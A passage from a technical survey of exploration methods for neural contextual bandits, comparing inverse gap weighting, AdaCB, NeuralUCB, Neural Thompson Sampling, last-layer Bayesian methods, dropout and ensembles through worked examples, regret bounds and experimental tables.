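For their experiments, Deb and colleagues turned six classification datasets into bandit problems with deterministic rewards of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Every 500 rounds, they increased the frequency of the class on which the learner was doing worst, so that the contexts were not a random sample. They compared their algorithms with neural epsilon-greedy and three methods that explore with gradients or a second network, including NeuralUCB, whose regret bound they argue can become linear. Averaged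 over 20 runs, NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six datasets. NeuSquareCB was also consistent, while the other methods' results varied widely.

These runs left out a small random term that the proof adds to the network's output, and separate tests showed that the term made little difference. The experiments therefore support gap weighting as a practical rule for small networks, but they don't test the theorem.

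### No record of past trials

Like softmax, inverse gap weighting gives two actions with the same predicted reward the same probability, even if the learner has tried one a thousand times and the other never.

Suppose again that the learner has 20 actions: one good, 18 poor and one new. The poor actions have a gap of 0.4, and the model predicts the same gap for the new one. With $\gamma=100$, each of these 19 actions has a probability of $1/60$. In 1,000 rounds the learner tries the new action about 17 times and the poor ones about 300 times, the same ratio as under epsilon-greedy. Gap weighting can direct exploration towards the new action only if the model happens to predict a higher reward for it than for the poor ones.

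Exploration here loses about 0.13 per round, which is within the $(K-1)/\gamma=0.19$ allowed in the proof of the regret bound. A larger $\gamma$ would reduce this loss, but the learner would then take longer to discover that the new action was better than predicted.

### Many actions

The waste grows with the number of actions. Suppose there are 10,000 articles, $\gamma=1{,}000$, and every article but the best has a predicted reward 0.02 below the best. The algorithm then chooses each of these other articles with probability $1/10{,}020$, so it chooses one of them in 99.8% of rounds.

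Some dependence on $K$ is unavoidable for a rule that works with every oracle, since no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{KT}$ regret when each action has to be learned separately. But linear models share information between actions, and Chu and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. SquareCB ignores the model's structure, so it loses this advantage.

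Later algorithms recover some of it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes SpannerIGW, which applies when actions have $d$ features. It combines gap weighting with an optimal design, a distribution over actions that covers every direction of the feature space, so the regret from exploring grows with $d$ rather than the number of actions. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends FALCON to large action spaces more generally, achieving near-optimal regret while still fitting the model only about $\log T$ times.

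### Reward scale

The rule also depends on the units of the reward, because dividing all rewards by 50 has the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by 50. Rescaling can help the learner in the wheel bandit. The rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 50 become 0.02, 0.024 and 1 when rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a learner that has seen only the two small rewards predicts a gap of 0.004. With five actions and $\gamma=50$, it takes each of the four apparently worse actions with probability $1/5.2$, or 19%, and the greedy one with probability 23%.

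This nearly uniform choice lowers the reward by only about 0.15 per round in the original units while the large reward remains undiscovered. At $\delta=0.95$, the learner finds a large reward about once every 53 rounds, compared with about once every 1,000 for epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.05$. If finding one large reward does not change the predictions elsewhere, the learner finds all four in about 440 rounds on average, while epsilon-greedy takes 8,500.

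The success comes more from the scale than from detecting unfamiliar contexts, since the learner explores just as much in the inner region. Rescaling by the rare reward also requires the designer to know its size in advance. Once the learner has found all the large rewards, it still loses about 0.5 per round with a constant $\gamma$ of 50, more than twice as much as epsilon-greedy.

The same setting would be a poor choice for a news page. With 20 articles, one with a click-through rate of 5% and the rest with 4%, a learner with accurate predictions and $\gamma=50$ would show the best article to only 7% of visitors. Exploring actions with small gaps is worthwhile in the wheel bandit because the possible gain is so large, whereas on the news page the learner can gain no more than the gap itself. The predictions alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to choose $\gamma$ to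 suit the problem.

### AdaCB

*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) reduces the waste by bringing back confidence bounds in a limited role. Its algorithm, AdaCB, keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one. When a context arrives, an action is a candidate only if it is the best under at least one function in this set. The learner chooses only among the candidates, using inverse gap weighting. If there is only one candidate, the learner does not explore.

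In the example with 20 actions, the learner eventually has enough data to exclude the 18 poor actions, while the new action remains a candidate. With two candidates left and $\gamma=100$, the new action's probability rises from 1.7% to 2.4%, and the reward lost to exploration falls from about 0.13 to 0.01 per round.

If its confidence set is too large, AdaCB excludes too few actions and behaves more like SquareCB, whereas a UCB learner would choose the overrated actions. If the set is too small, AdaCB may exclude the best action.

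For $N$ candidate functions, AdaCB's regret is at most order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, up to logarithmic factors. It can fall to order $K\log N/\Delta$ if the best action's expected reward is at least $\Delta$ higher than any other action's in every context and the disagreement coefficient is small. This coefficient is small when all nearly optimal policies differ from the best one only within the same small group of contexts. It is large in the example where upper confidence bounds fail, because each alternative differs from the best policy in a different context. Foster and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can avoid some dependence on this coefficient.

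The experiments used a simplified AdaCB with linear models on 516 classification datasets. The table gives net wins, the number of datasets on which an algorithm did significantly better than its opponent minus the number on which it did significantly worse. RegCB is an upper-confidence-bound method for general models.

| Opponent | SquareCB, 3 or more actions | AdaCB, 3 or more actions | SquareCB, all datasets | AdaCB, all datasets |
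|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +55 | +64 | +86 | +114 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +45 | +58 | +69 | +111 |
| RegCB | −5 | +21 | −71 | −20 |
| SquareCB | – | +23 | – | +44 |

Gap weighting alone clearly beat greedy choice and epsilon-greedy, and excluding actions improved it further. On datasets with three or more actions, AdaCB beat every other method. But RegCB was ahead overall because it did better on the around 400 datasets with only two actions.

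The comparison is somewhat biased towards AdaCB, because Foster and colleagues tried 36 settings for AdaCB and 12 for SquareCB, then reported each algorithm's best setting on each dataset. The version of AdaCB they tested replaced the exact confidence sets with a fast approximation designed for online learners.

Computing the exact sets would be impractical for a neural network. The learner can compute them by repeatedly fitting the model to reweighted data, but for non-convex function classes such as neural networks, this takes on the order of $KT^3$ fits, or roughly ten billion for ten actions and 1,000 rounds. A neural version of AdaCB would therefore need a faster way to estimate the network's uncertainty.

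## Uncertainty from a network's features, gradients and errors

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling need a measure of the reward model's uncertainty about each action, and AdaCB needs one to rule actions out. Training a network does not produce this measure, but a learner can compute it from a single trained network, using the features in its last hidden layer, the gradient of its output or the errors of its past predictions.

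### The last-layer method

The last hidden layer of a network turns a context and an action into a vector of features $z(x,a)$, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of these features. The last-layer method, also called neural linear, treats the features as fixed and applies the theory of linear models to them:

1. Train the network on the rewards observed so far.
2. Freeze the hidden layers and compute the features $z_s$ of the action taken in each past round $s$.
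3. Run Bayesian linear regression of the rewards on these features:

$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=A_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}r_sz_s.$$

4. In each round, either take the action with the highest value of $z^\top\hat\theta_t+\alpha\sqrt{z^\top A_t^{-1}z}$, or draw weights from $\mathcal N(\hat\theta_t,v^2A_t^{-1})$ and take the action that is best under them.
5. Add each new reward to the two sums, and retrain the network from time to time.

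The formulas are the same as in LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, with $z$ in place of $x$. With 100 features, $A_t$ has only 10,000 entries, however many weights the hidden layers contain. The algorithm can therefore update the regression immediately after each new reward, while the network changes only at the next retraining.

Riquelme and colleagues use Thompson sampling in their version, NeuralLinear. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) instead add a confidence bonus in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. By "shallow exploration" they mean exploring only through the output weights. They retrain the network at fixed intervals and prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for very wide networks.

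### When the features change

The regression takes little compute because the two sums summarise all past data. But each record contributes to the sums through the features the network computed at the time. Retraining changes the features for the same visitor and article, so the old sums no longer match the network's current features.

In the earlier LinUCB example, with 99 observations along one feature and 3 along the other, the widths were 0.1 and 0.5. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so retraining from a new random start could produce the same two features in reverse order. If the learner keeps the old matrix, the well-tested action then gets a width of 0.5 and the barely tested one gets 0.1. Retraining from the previous weights usually changes the features less, but the widths can still be wrong.

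A learner that has stored every record can recompute both sums after each retraining. For a million records and 100 features, this takes about ten billion multiplications, plus running every record through the network again. Xu and colleagues instead leave the old feature vectors in the matrix. This does little harm in the extremely wide networks their theorem covers, because training barely moves the weights. In networks of ordinary size, training changes the features substantially, which is the reason for using a network.

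Zahavy and Mannor proposed a repair for learners with limited memory in *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019), and Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor developed it further in 2021. Their method, likelihood matching, assumes that retraining should not change how uncertain the learner is about examples it has already seen. For each example $j$ still in memory, the learner calculates the variance of its predicted reward under the old features, $s_j^2=z_{j,\mathrm{old}}^\top\Sigma_{\mathrm{old}}\,z_{j,\mathrm{old}}$, where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the old covariance matrix of the output weights. It then looks for a new covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that gives the same variances under the new features, by minimising

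$$\sum_j\bigl(z_j^\top\Sigma z_j-s_j^2\bigr)^2.$$

*Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) describes computing the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by gradient descent. After each step, any negative eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is set to zero, because it would imply a negative variance. The resulting matrix is the prior covariance for later data, and the retrained network's output weights are the prior mean.

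In the example with the swapped features, the two actions have old variances of 0.01 and 0.25. Matching them exchanges the two diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, which makes both widths right again. In larger problems, the stored examples may not determine $\Sigma$. A covariance matrix for 100 features has 5,050 separate entries, so a few hundred examples leave most of them undetermined. Matching also carries over old mistakes. If the old features did not distinguish two kinds of visitor, data on one kind made the learner confident about both, and it stays confident even if the new features distinguish them.

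### NeuralUCB

The last-layer method ignores any uncertainty about the hidden layers. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, include it by using the gradient $g(x)$ of the network's output with respect to all its weights. Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the prediction changes with one weight. If the weights change by a small vector $\Delta$, the prediction changes by about $g(x)^\top\Delta$, so the network behaves locally like a linear model with $g(x)$ as its feature vector. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, takes the action with the highest value of

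$$f(x;\theta)+\gamma\sqrt{\frac{g(x)^\top Z^{-1}g(x)}{m}},\qquad Z=\lambda I+\frac1m\sum_s g_sg_s^\top,$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's prediction, $x$ describes both the context and the action, $m$ is the width of the hidden layers, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. For a linear model, the gradient is simply $x$, and the rule is the same as LinUCB.

The last-layer features are part of this gradient, because they are the derivatives with respect to the output weights. A tiny network shows what the other derivatives add. Let

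$$f(x)=v\max(0,\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2),$$

with all three weights currently equal to 1. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give the hidden unit a value of 1. After 99 observations of the first input and none of the second, the last-layer method with $\lambda=1$ gives both a width of 0.10. The gradients with respect to $(w_1,w_2,v)$ are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, which give widths of 0.10 and 1.23. The larger width is appropriate, since the prediction for the second input depends on $w_2$ and no observation so far has provided any information about that weight.

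Zhou and colleagues' method uses a matrix $Z$ with as many rows and columns as the network has weights. One of their tests uses images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. They give each of the ten classes its own copy of the pixels, so the input has 7,840 numbers, and a network with 100 hidden units has about 784,000 weights. Storing $Z$ would take about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per entry. According to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), inverting such a matrix is often intractable in production, and last-layer methods have the same problem when that layer is large.

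For their tests on real data, Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal of $Z$, which needs one number per weight. This shortcut ignores how the weights act together. Suppose two weights have had the gradient $(1,1)$ in all 99 observations. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With the full matrix, a new input with gradient $(1,-1)$ has a width of 1.41, the same as with no data, and one with gradient $(1,1)$ has a width of 0.10. With the diagonal alone, both have a width of 0.14, so the learner has no more reason to explore the first input than the second.

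Even so, NeuralUCB did well in experiments on three simulated reward functions and four classification datasets. Its regret was substantially lower than that of linear methods, with an epsilon-greedy network in between. Zhou and colleagues tuned every method and reported results for its best setting, but a live system could not be tuned this way in advance. The comparison with epsilon-greedy suggests that even a crude gradient bonus directs exploration better than uniform random picks.

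### Neural Thompson Sampling

In *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the learner draws a reward for each action from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose standard deviation is proportional to the gradient width. It then takes the action with the highest draw.

Linear Thompson sampling draws one set of weights for all actions, so similar actions get similar sampled rewards. Neural Thompson Sampling draws each action's reward separately, which avoids drawing hundreds of thousands of weights but means that similar actions can get very different sampled rewards. Suppose a site has 1,000 nearly identical articles, each with a predicted click rate of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of 1,000 separate draws is about 7.2% on average, so the learner would almost never choose a better article with a well-established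 rate of 5%. With a shared draw, the 1,000 articles would all have nearly the same sampled rate, which would exceed 5% only about 16% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets with up to ten actions, again using 100 hidden units and the diagonal shortcut. It was among the best methods on all six and significantly better than every other method on two. When they delayed the rewards and delivered them in batches, regret rose much less under Neural Thompson Sampling than under NeuralUCB, in line with Chapelle and Li's earlier result for bandits without context.

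### The guarantee and the effective dimension

Zhou and colleagues proved a regret bound that they summarise as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\tilde O\bigl(\tilde d\sqrt T\bigr),$$

where the tilde on the $O$ hides logarithmic factors and $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for Neural Thompson Sampling. Both theorems allow any bounded reward function, so they seem to remove the realizability assumption.

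The proof treats the network as a linear model in its gradients. If the hidden layers are wide enough, training can fit the data while moving the weights only slightly from their random starting values. The gradients then hardly change during the run, and some weights close to those starting values give the true expected reward of every action that comes up. Zhou and colleagues can therefore reuse Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' confidence sets for linear models.

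The linear bound grows with the number of features, which here would be the number of weights and would make the bound useless. The effective dimension replaces it. Let $K$ be the number of actions and $H$ the neural tangent kernel matrix, which contains the similarity between every pair of the $TK$ input vectors in the run. Then

$$\tilde d=\frac{\ln\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

A run of 10,000 rounds with ten actions has 100,000 vectors. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and that each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the vectors fall into 20 equally large groups, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, $\tilde d$ is about 15. If no two vectors are similar, $\tilde d$ is about 6,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 1,500 in the first case and 600,000 in the second. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret in 10,000 rounds cannot exceed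 10,000 anyway, so the second bound adds no information.

The full theorem contains another quantity. Write $h$ for the vector of true expected rewards of all $TK$ inputs. The bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}\,\sqrt{\max\bigl(\tilde d,\;h^\top H^{-1}h\bigr)},$$

which equals $\tilde d\sqrt T$ only if $h^\top H^{-1}h$ is no larger than $\tilde d$. This quantity measures how large the changes to the weights must be to reproduce the true rewards. It corresponds to the bound $S$ on the length of the true weights in the linear theory, and the designer has to know a limit on it in advance. Realizability thus returns in another form: any reward function is allowed, but the guarantee is good only for those that the kernel can express easily.

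Like the bound for NeuSquareCB, the theorem requires $H$ to be positive definite and the layers to be very wide. One of the lower bounds on the width grows like $T^6K^6$. For 1,000 rounds and ten actions, this is $10^{24}$ units per layer, ignoring constants, whereas the networks in the experiments had 20 or 100. The theorem also does not cover the diagonal shortcut.

A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the wide-network theory does not fully explain why NeuralUCB works. They tested a version that keeps the gradients at their starting values and fits a linear model to them, which is close to what the proof assumes. This version had higher regret than NeuralUCB, whose network learns new features during the run.

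### When the bound is empty

Deb and colleagues, who proposed NeuSquareCB as an alternative, showed that the bounds for both algorithms can grow at least in proportion to $T$. Their argument uses the eigenvectors of $H$, which are the independent directions in which the inputs vary. A direction with a large eigenvalue adds to the effective dimension. A direction with a small eigenvalue adds little to it, but any part of the rewards along that direction adds a lot to $h^\top H^{-1}h$. If the reward vector has a component of at least a constant size along every eigenvector, each direction increases the bound through either the effective dimension or $h^\top H^{-1}h$.

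In the simplest case, all the eigenvalues are equal and small, and halving them roughly halves the effective dimension but doubles $h^\top H^{-1}h$. The bound depends on the product of the two, so it does not improve. For unequal eigenvalues, Deb and colleagues showed that the bound is at least of order $\sqrt K\,T$. Before the run begins, an adversary could fix contexts and rewards that make the bound this large.

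This result makes the guarantee uninformative in the worst case, because regret cannot exceed $T$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It does not show that NeuralUCB or Neural Thompson Sampling would have linear regret on these problems, because Deb and colleagues calculated the value of a formula in a theorem and did not follow the algorithms' choices. A heading in their appendix that refers to linear "regret for NeuralUCB" is therefore misleading. An algorithm can do much better than its bound, as UCB1 does when two articles have similar click-through rates.

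The problem does not depend on specially chosen rewards. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) point out in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* that, for ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the best known general upper bound on the effective dimension grows like $T^{(d-1)/d}$. With 20 inputs, $\tilde d\sqrt T$ then grows like $T^{1.45}$, faster than the number of rounds $T$, so the guarantee is informative only with further assumptions about the contexts.

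*Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (2021) obtains a sublinear bound for general contexts by adapting Chu and colleagues' more elaborate algorithm for linear models. The bound is of order $\sqrt{\tilde dT}$, or $T^{0.975}$ for 20 inputs. This settles the theoretical question but guarantees little in practice, since halving the bound on the average loss per round would require a run about a trillion times longer. Salgia and colleagues report that the algorithm explores too much in experiments.

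Their own bound improves when the network's units are smoother than ReLUs. With 20 inputs and units that compute $\max(0,u)^{10}$, the rate falls from $T^{0.975}$ to $T^{0.75}$. Part of this gain comes from a stronger assumption. The true reward function must belong to the class that the kernel defines, and that class is smaller when the units are smoother.

One defence of the original bounds is that real contexts are not worst cases. Zhou and colleagues note that $\tilde d$ grows only logarithmically with $T$ in some special cases, and Zhang and colleagues show that it stays limited if all contexts lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Profiles of real visitors probably have such structure, since many attributes are correlated. A designer could check this by computing $\tilde d$ on a sample of logged contexts. A small value would make $\tilde d\sqrt T$ a more plausible description of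 how regret grows, but the proof would still apply only to networks that nobody can build.

### Adding gradient information to the last layer

The full gradient matrix is too large, and the last layer alone can miss uncertainty that comes from earlier layers. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, propose a compromise called Rich-BLL. Let $u(x)$ be the gradient with respect to all weights before the output layer. They look for a matrix $M$ that predicts this long vector from the last-layer features, by minimising

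$$\sum_i\bigl\|u(x_i)-Mz(x_i)\bigr\|^2$$

over the training data. The approximation $u(x)\approx Mz(x)$ lets them carry out the whole calculation in the small feature space. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward noise, the covariance matrix of the output weights becomes

$$\Bigl(\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_i z_iz_i^\top+(I+M^\top M)^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The ordinary last-layer method uses $I$ where Rich-BLL uses $I+M^\top M$. Rich-BLL is therefore the same regression with a wider prior, and the gradients of the earlier layers determine how much wider it is in each direction. Its estimated uncertainty is never lower than that of the ordinary method. Once $M$ is known, the regression takes no more computation than the ordinary method, and using a random subset of the data reduces the computation.

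The change matters most where data are scarce. With one feature, a noise variance of 1 and $M^\top M=24$, it raises the standard deviation from 1 to 5 when there are no data. After three observations of the feature at a value of 1, it raises the standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.57, and after 99 the two methods' standard deviations agree to within 1%.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method with Thompson sampling on the wheel bandit, where large rewards occur only in an outer ring that shrinks as $\delta$ approaches 1. The table gives regret scaled so that choosing actions uniformly at random scores 100. VBLL, a method by Harrison, Willes and Snoek, learns an approximate posterior over the output weights while training the network.

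| $\delta$ | Rich-BLL | Ordinary last layer | NeuralLinear | VBLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.95 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.60 | 5.30 | 4.32 | 2.54 |
| 0.95 | 4.70 | 12.10 | 11.42 | 4.82 |
| 0.99 | 21.80 | 55.80 | 52.64 | 24.44 |

Rich-BLL cut the regret of the ordinary last-layer method by at least half at every level of difficulty, and the version that used a subset of the data did about as well. This supports the claim that ordinary last-layer methods explore too little when rewards are rare. It is weaker evidence that the missing uncertainty has to come from the gradients, because VBLL uses only the last layer and did about equally well, although the VBLL and NeuralLinear results come from an earlier paper, not the same runs. The comparison also lacks a last-layer method with a prior that is simply wider in all directions, which would explore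 more too.

Some evidence from outside bandits suggests that the extra uncertainty falls on inputs unlike the training data. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on red wines and checked whether it was more uncertain about white ones. Rich-BLL gave the white wine the higher uncertainty in 96% of pairs of one white and one red wine, compared with 88% for the ordinary method.

However, Rich-BLL still computes its uncertainty from $z(x)$ alone. It can correct uncertainty that is too low for a given set of features, but it always gives two inputs with the same last-layer features the same width, even if the inputs themselves differ. In the network with one hidden unit, it gives both inputs a width of 0.10, although the full gradient gives the untested one a width of 1.23.

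### Learning from past errors

In the bandit experiments, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues set the noise variance to the average squared error of recent predictions. Sample Average Uncertainty, which Zhu and Rigotti introduced in *Deep Bandits Show-Off* (2021), derives the entire uncertainty estimate from such errors. For each action $a$, the learner keeps the number of trials $n_a$ and the average squared error

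$$\tau_a^2=\frac1{n_a}\sum_{s:\,a_s=a}(r_s-\hat y_s)^2,$$

where $\hat y_s$ is the prediction that the network made before it saw the reward $r_s$. The learner then treats $\tau_a/\sqrt{n_a}$ as the standard deviation of the predicted reward, and uses it for Thompson sampling or for a bonus.

For an article with a click-through rate of 5%, even accurate predictions have a typical error of about 0.22. After 1,000 showings, the estimated uncertainty is $0.22/\sqrt{1000}$, which matches the standard error of an average. The method needs only two numbers per action and works with any network, so it can replace epsilon-greedy with hardly any extra computation.

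Its weakness is that the uncertainty estimate for an action is the same in every context. In the wheel bandit with $\delta=0.95$, for example, the network might first predict 0 for action 2 and, after a reward of about 1, predict 1 from then on. After $n$ trials of action 2 without a large reward, the standard deviation is about $1/n$. After 20 trials, it is 0.05, and the predicted reward for action 1 is higher by 0.2, or four standard deviations. The learner then practically stops trying action 2, even in contexts unlike any in which it has tried it. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 20 trials fell in the part of the ring where action 2 gives a reward of 50.

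Noise estimates can also improve the last-layer method. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) weights each observation by the inverse of its noise variance, so that precise rewards count for more in the matrix $A_t$. A click with a probability of 5% has a variance of 0.0475, while the maximum for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.25. Using the actual variance instead of the maximum gives each observation about five times as much weight, which makes the width less than half as large when data dominate the prior. Oh and colleagues used the same idea in 2025 for comparisons between two actions. The regret analysis again assumes a positive definite kernel matrix, so it has the same limits as the other wide-network results.

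EE-Net, which Ban, Yan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a second network to estimate the reward network's error in each context. Unlike a squared error, this estimate has a sign, which indicates whether the predicted reward is too high or too low. The second network learns to predict the actual reward minus the first network's prediction. Its input is the gradient of the first network, the same vector that NeuralUCB uses for its bonus. The learner takes the action with the highest sum of the two networks' outputs.

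If the first network predicts a click rate of 4% for visitors whose true rate is 5%, the second network's target is 0.96 after a click and −0.04 otherwise, which averages 0.01. If the second network learns this average, adding its output to the first network's prediction gives the true rate. The noise in individual clicks averages out in these signed errors, whereas it accumulates in squared errors. The correction can also be negative, so unlike an upper confidence bound, it can lower the score of an action whose reward the first network overestimates.

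However, the second network, like the first, learns only from the actions the learner has taken. Its output for an action without data is an extrapolation and may be too high or too low. If it predicted every error perfectly, the sum of the two networks' outputs would be a better reward model, and the learner would be choosing greedily. EE-Net therefore explores well only if the first network's errors on frequently tried actions resemble its errors on those rarely or never tried.

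As Deb and colleagues point out, EE-Net's regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ does not depend on the effective dimension, but it assumes that contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The analyzed algorithm also stores the networks from all earlier rounds and picks one at random for its predictions. In the handwritten-digit example, with 784,000 weights, saving just the first network in each of 10,000 rounds would take about 31 gigabytes.

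## Uncertainty from dropout, ensembles and sampling

Thompson sampling needs only one plausible reward model at a time, so a learner can use it without a formula for the network's uncertainty if it can produce plausible networks some other way. Using one drawn network for all actions also gives similar actions similar predictions, unlike Neural Thompson Sampling, which draws each action's reward separately. Researchers have produced plausible networks by switching off parts of a network, sampling its weights, training several networks, adding noise to the training steps, and filling in unobserved outcomes.

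### Dropout

Dropout is a common safeguard against overfitting. At each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the network cannot rely on any particular combination. At prediction time all the units are normally on. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed switching units off at prediction time too. Each pass through the network then gives a slightly different prediction, and the spread over many passes is the uncertainty estimate. For Thompson sampling, the learner draws one selection of units, scores all the actions with it and picks the one with the highest score. This adds almost no computation, since there is only one network and its training does not change.

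Their justification comes from variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If $q$ is a distribution over the weights $\omega$, the method minimises

$$-\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(\text{data}\mid\omega)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr).$$

The first term is small if weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ departs from the prior $p(\omega)$. In dropout, drawing from $q$ means setting random columns of the trained weight matrices to zero. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights approximately minimises this objective for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model closely related to wide networks.

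Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far beyond the range of the data. The predictions were implausible, but they varied widely across dropout samples, which signalled high uncertainty. A standard network's output included no such signal. The size of the spread depended on the type of unit. For tanh units, Gal and Ghahramani had to draw bands of eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

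A spread that grows away from the data is useful for exploration, but it must also shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that dropout does not guarantee that it will shrink. If the learner sees every record twice, or a thousand times, the average loss stays the same for every setting of the weights, so training with the same penalty gives the same network and the same spread.

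They worked out the simplest case, a linear model that estimates a single average reward as the sum of $d$ weights, each of which stays on with probability $p$. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

$$\sigma=\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With 100 units and a dropout rate of $p=0.5$, the standard deviation of the predicted reward is always 10% of its mean, however many observations the learner has. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and each has its own 100 units. Even if the learner estimated both averages exactly, Thompson sampling with dropout would keep choosing the worse arm in about 10% of rounds, as often as epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.2. Osband and colleagues proved that regret is linear in a two-arm problem like this for any fixed dropout rate.

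If an arm has been tried only once and returned no reward, the formula gives a mean and standard deviation of zero. The learner then treats the arm as certainly worthless and stops choosing it. In this model, dropout therefore prevents any further exploration of such an arm, although it causes too much exploration of an arm that has returned a reward.

In a small regression test using a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Osband and colleagues again found that the dropout spread did not converge as data increased. A later version of the method learns the dropout rate from the data, so the spread can shrink. They acknowledge that this improves the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves.

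### Mean-field distributions over the weights

Variational inference can also use a family in which every weight has its own normal distribution:

$$q(\omega)=\prod_j \mathcal N(\omega_j;\,m_j,\,s_j^2).$$

A mean-field factorisation treats the network's weights as independent, each with its own distribution with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations together. For each decision, the learner draws every weight from its distribution and acts on the resulting network. Unlike the dropout rate, the standard deviations can shrink as data accumulate. The method doubles the number of parameters and, according to Gal and Ghahramani, training also takes longer to converge.

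Treating a network's weights as independent poorly describes how data constrain them. In the earlier example of two weights, all 99 observations had the gradient $(1,1)$, so the data determine the weights' sum but not their difference. With a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71. If the learner drew the two weights independently with that standard deviation, most draws would get the sum wrong and fit the data badly. The variational objective avoids this by cutting both standard deviations to 0.10. The prediction for a new input with gradient $(1,-1)$ then has a standard deviation of 0.14, instead of 1.41 under the exact posterior.

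These are the same figures that NeuralUCB's diagonal shortcut gave, because the best mean-field approximation to a normal posterior keeps only the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix. The approximation always understates the uncertainty about individual weights. Osband and colleagues make the same criticism and add that prior knowledge about rewards is hard to turn into a prior for each weight, and that many applications to reinforcement learning therefore use hardly any prior.

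### Ensembles and the bootstrap

An ensemble uses several trained networks, called members, instead of an explicit distribution over weights. In each round, the learner picks one member at random and takes the action with the highest reward predicted by that member. If the members' predictions for an action differ, some of them will rank it highest, so the learner will sometimes take it.

The members have to differ in the right way, and linear models show how to arrange this. Let the reward noise have variance $\sigma^2$. For each member, the learner adds fresh noise of the same variance to every recorded reward to get $\tilde r_s$, draws a random weight vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior $\mathcal N(0,(\sigma^2/\lambda)I)$, and minimises

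$$\sum_s\bigl(\tilde r_s-x_s^\top\theta\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2.$$

The solution is an exact draw from the posterior, so the learner can sample by ordinary training. It can apply the same method to a neural network, but the draws are then no longer exact.

Both sources of randomness are necessary. Suppose a model has one weight and a feature that is always 1, with $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$. After $n$ observations the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, but the noise in the rewards alone produces a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/(n+1)$. After 99 observations the two are almost equal, at 0.100 and 0.099. After three they are 0.50 and 0.43. With no observations they are 1 and 0, so where there are no data, all of the spread comes from the random draw $\tilde\theta$.

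Most ensembles leave that draw out. They usually replace the added noise with the bootstrap, in which each member trains on its own random selection of the records. Osband and colleagues, for instance, include each record with probability 1/2. The bootstrap's advantage is that the designer does not need to know the noise level. But if an arm produced no reward in its only trial, no selection of the records contains a success, and even an ensemble of a thousand members is no more likely to try that arm again than a single greedy learner.

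For the same reason, networks can make similar predictions on inputs absent from their training data. Osband and colleagues fitted ensembles of small networks to eleven points between −1 and 1, with a target of 5 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Members that differed only in their random starting weights made nearly the same predictions everywhere. Bootstrapped members disagreed to the right of the data because some of their training samples omitted the point with target 5. To the left, where every nearby target was zero, they all predicted zero.

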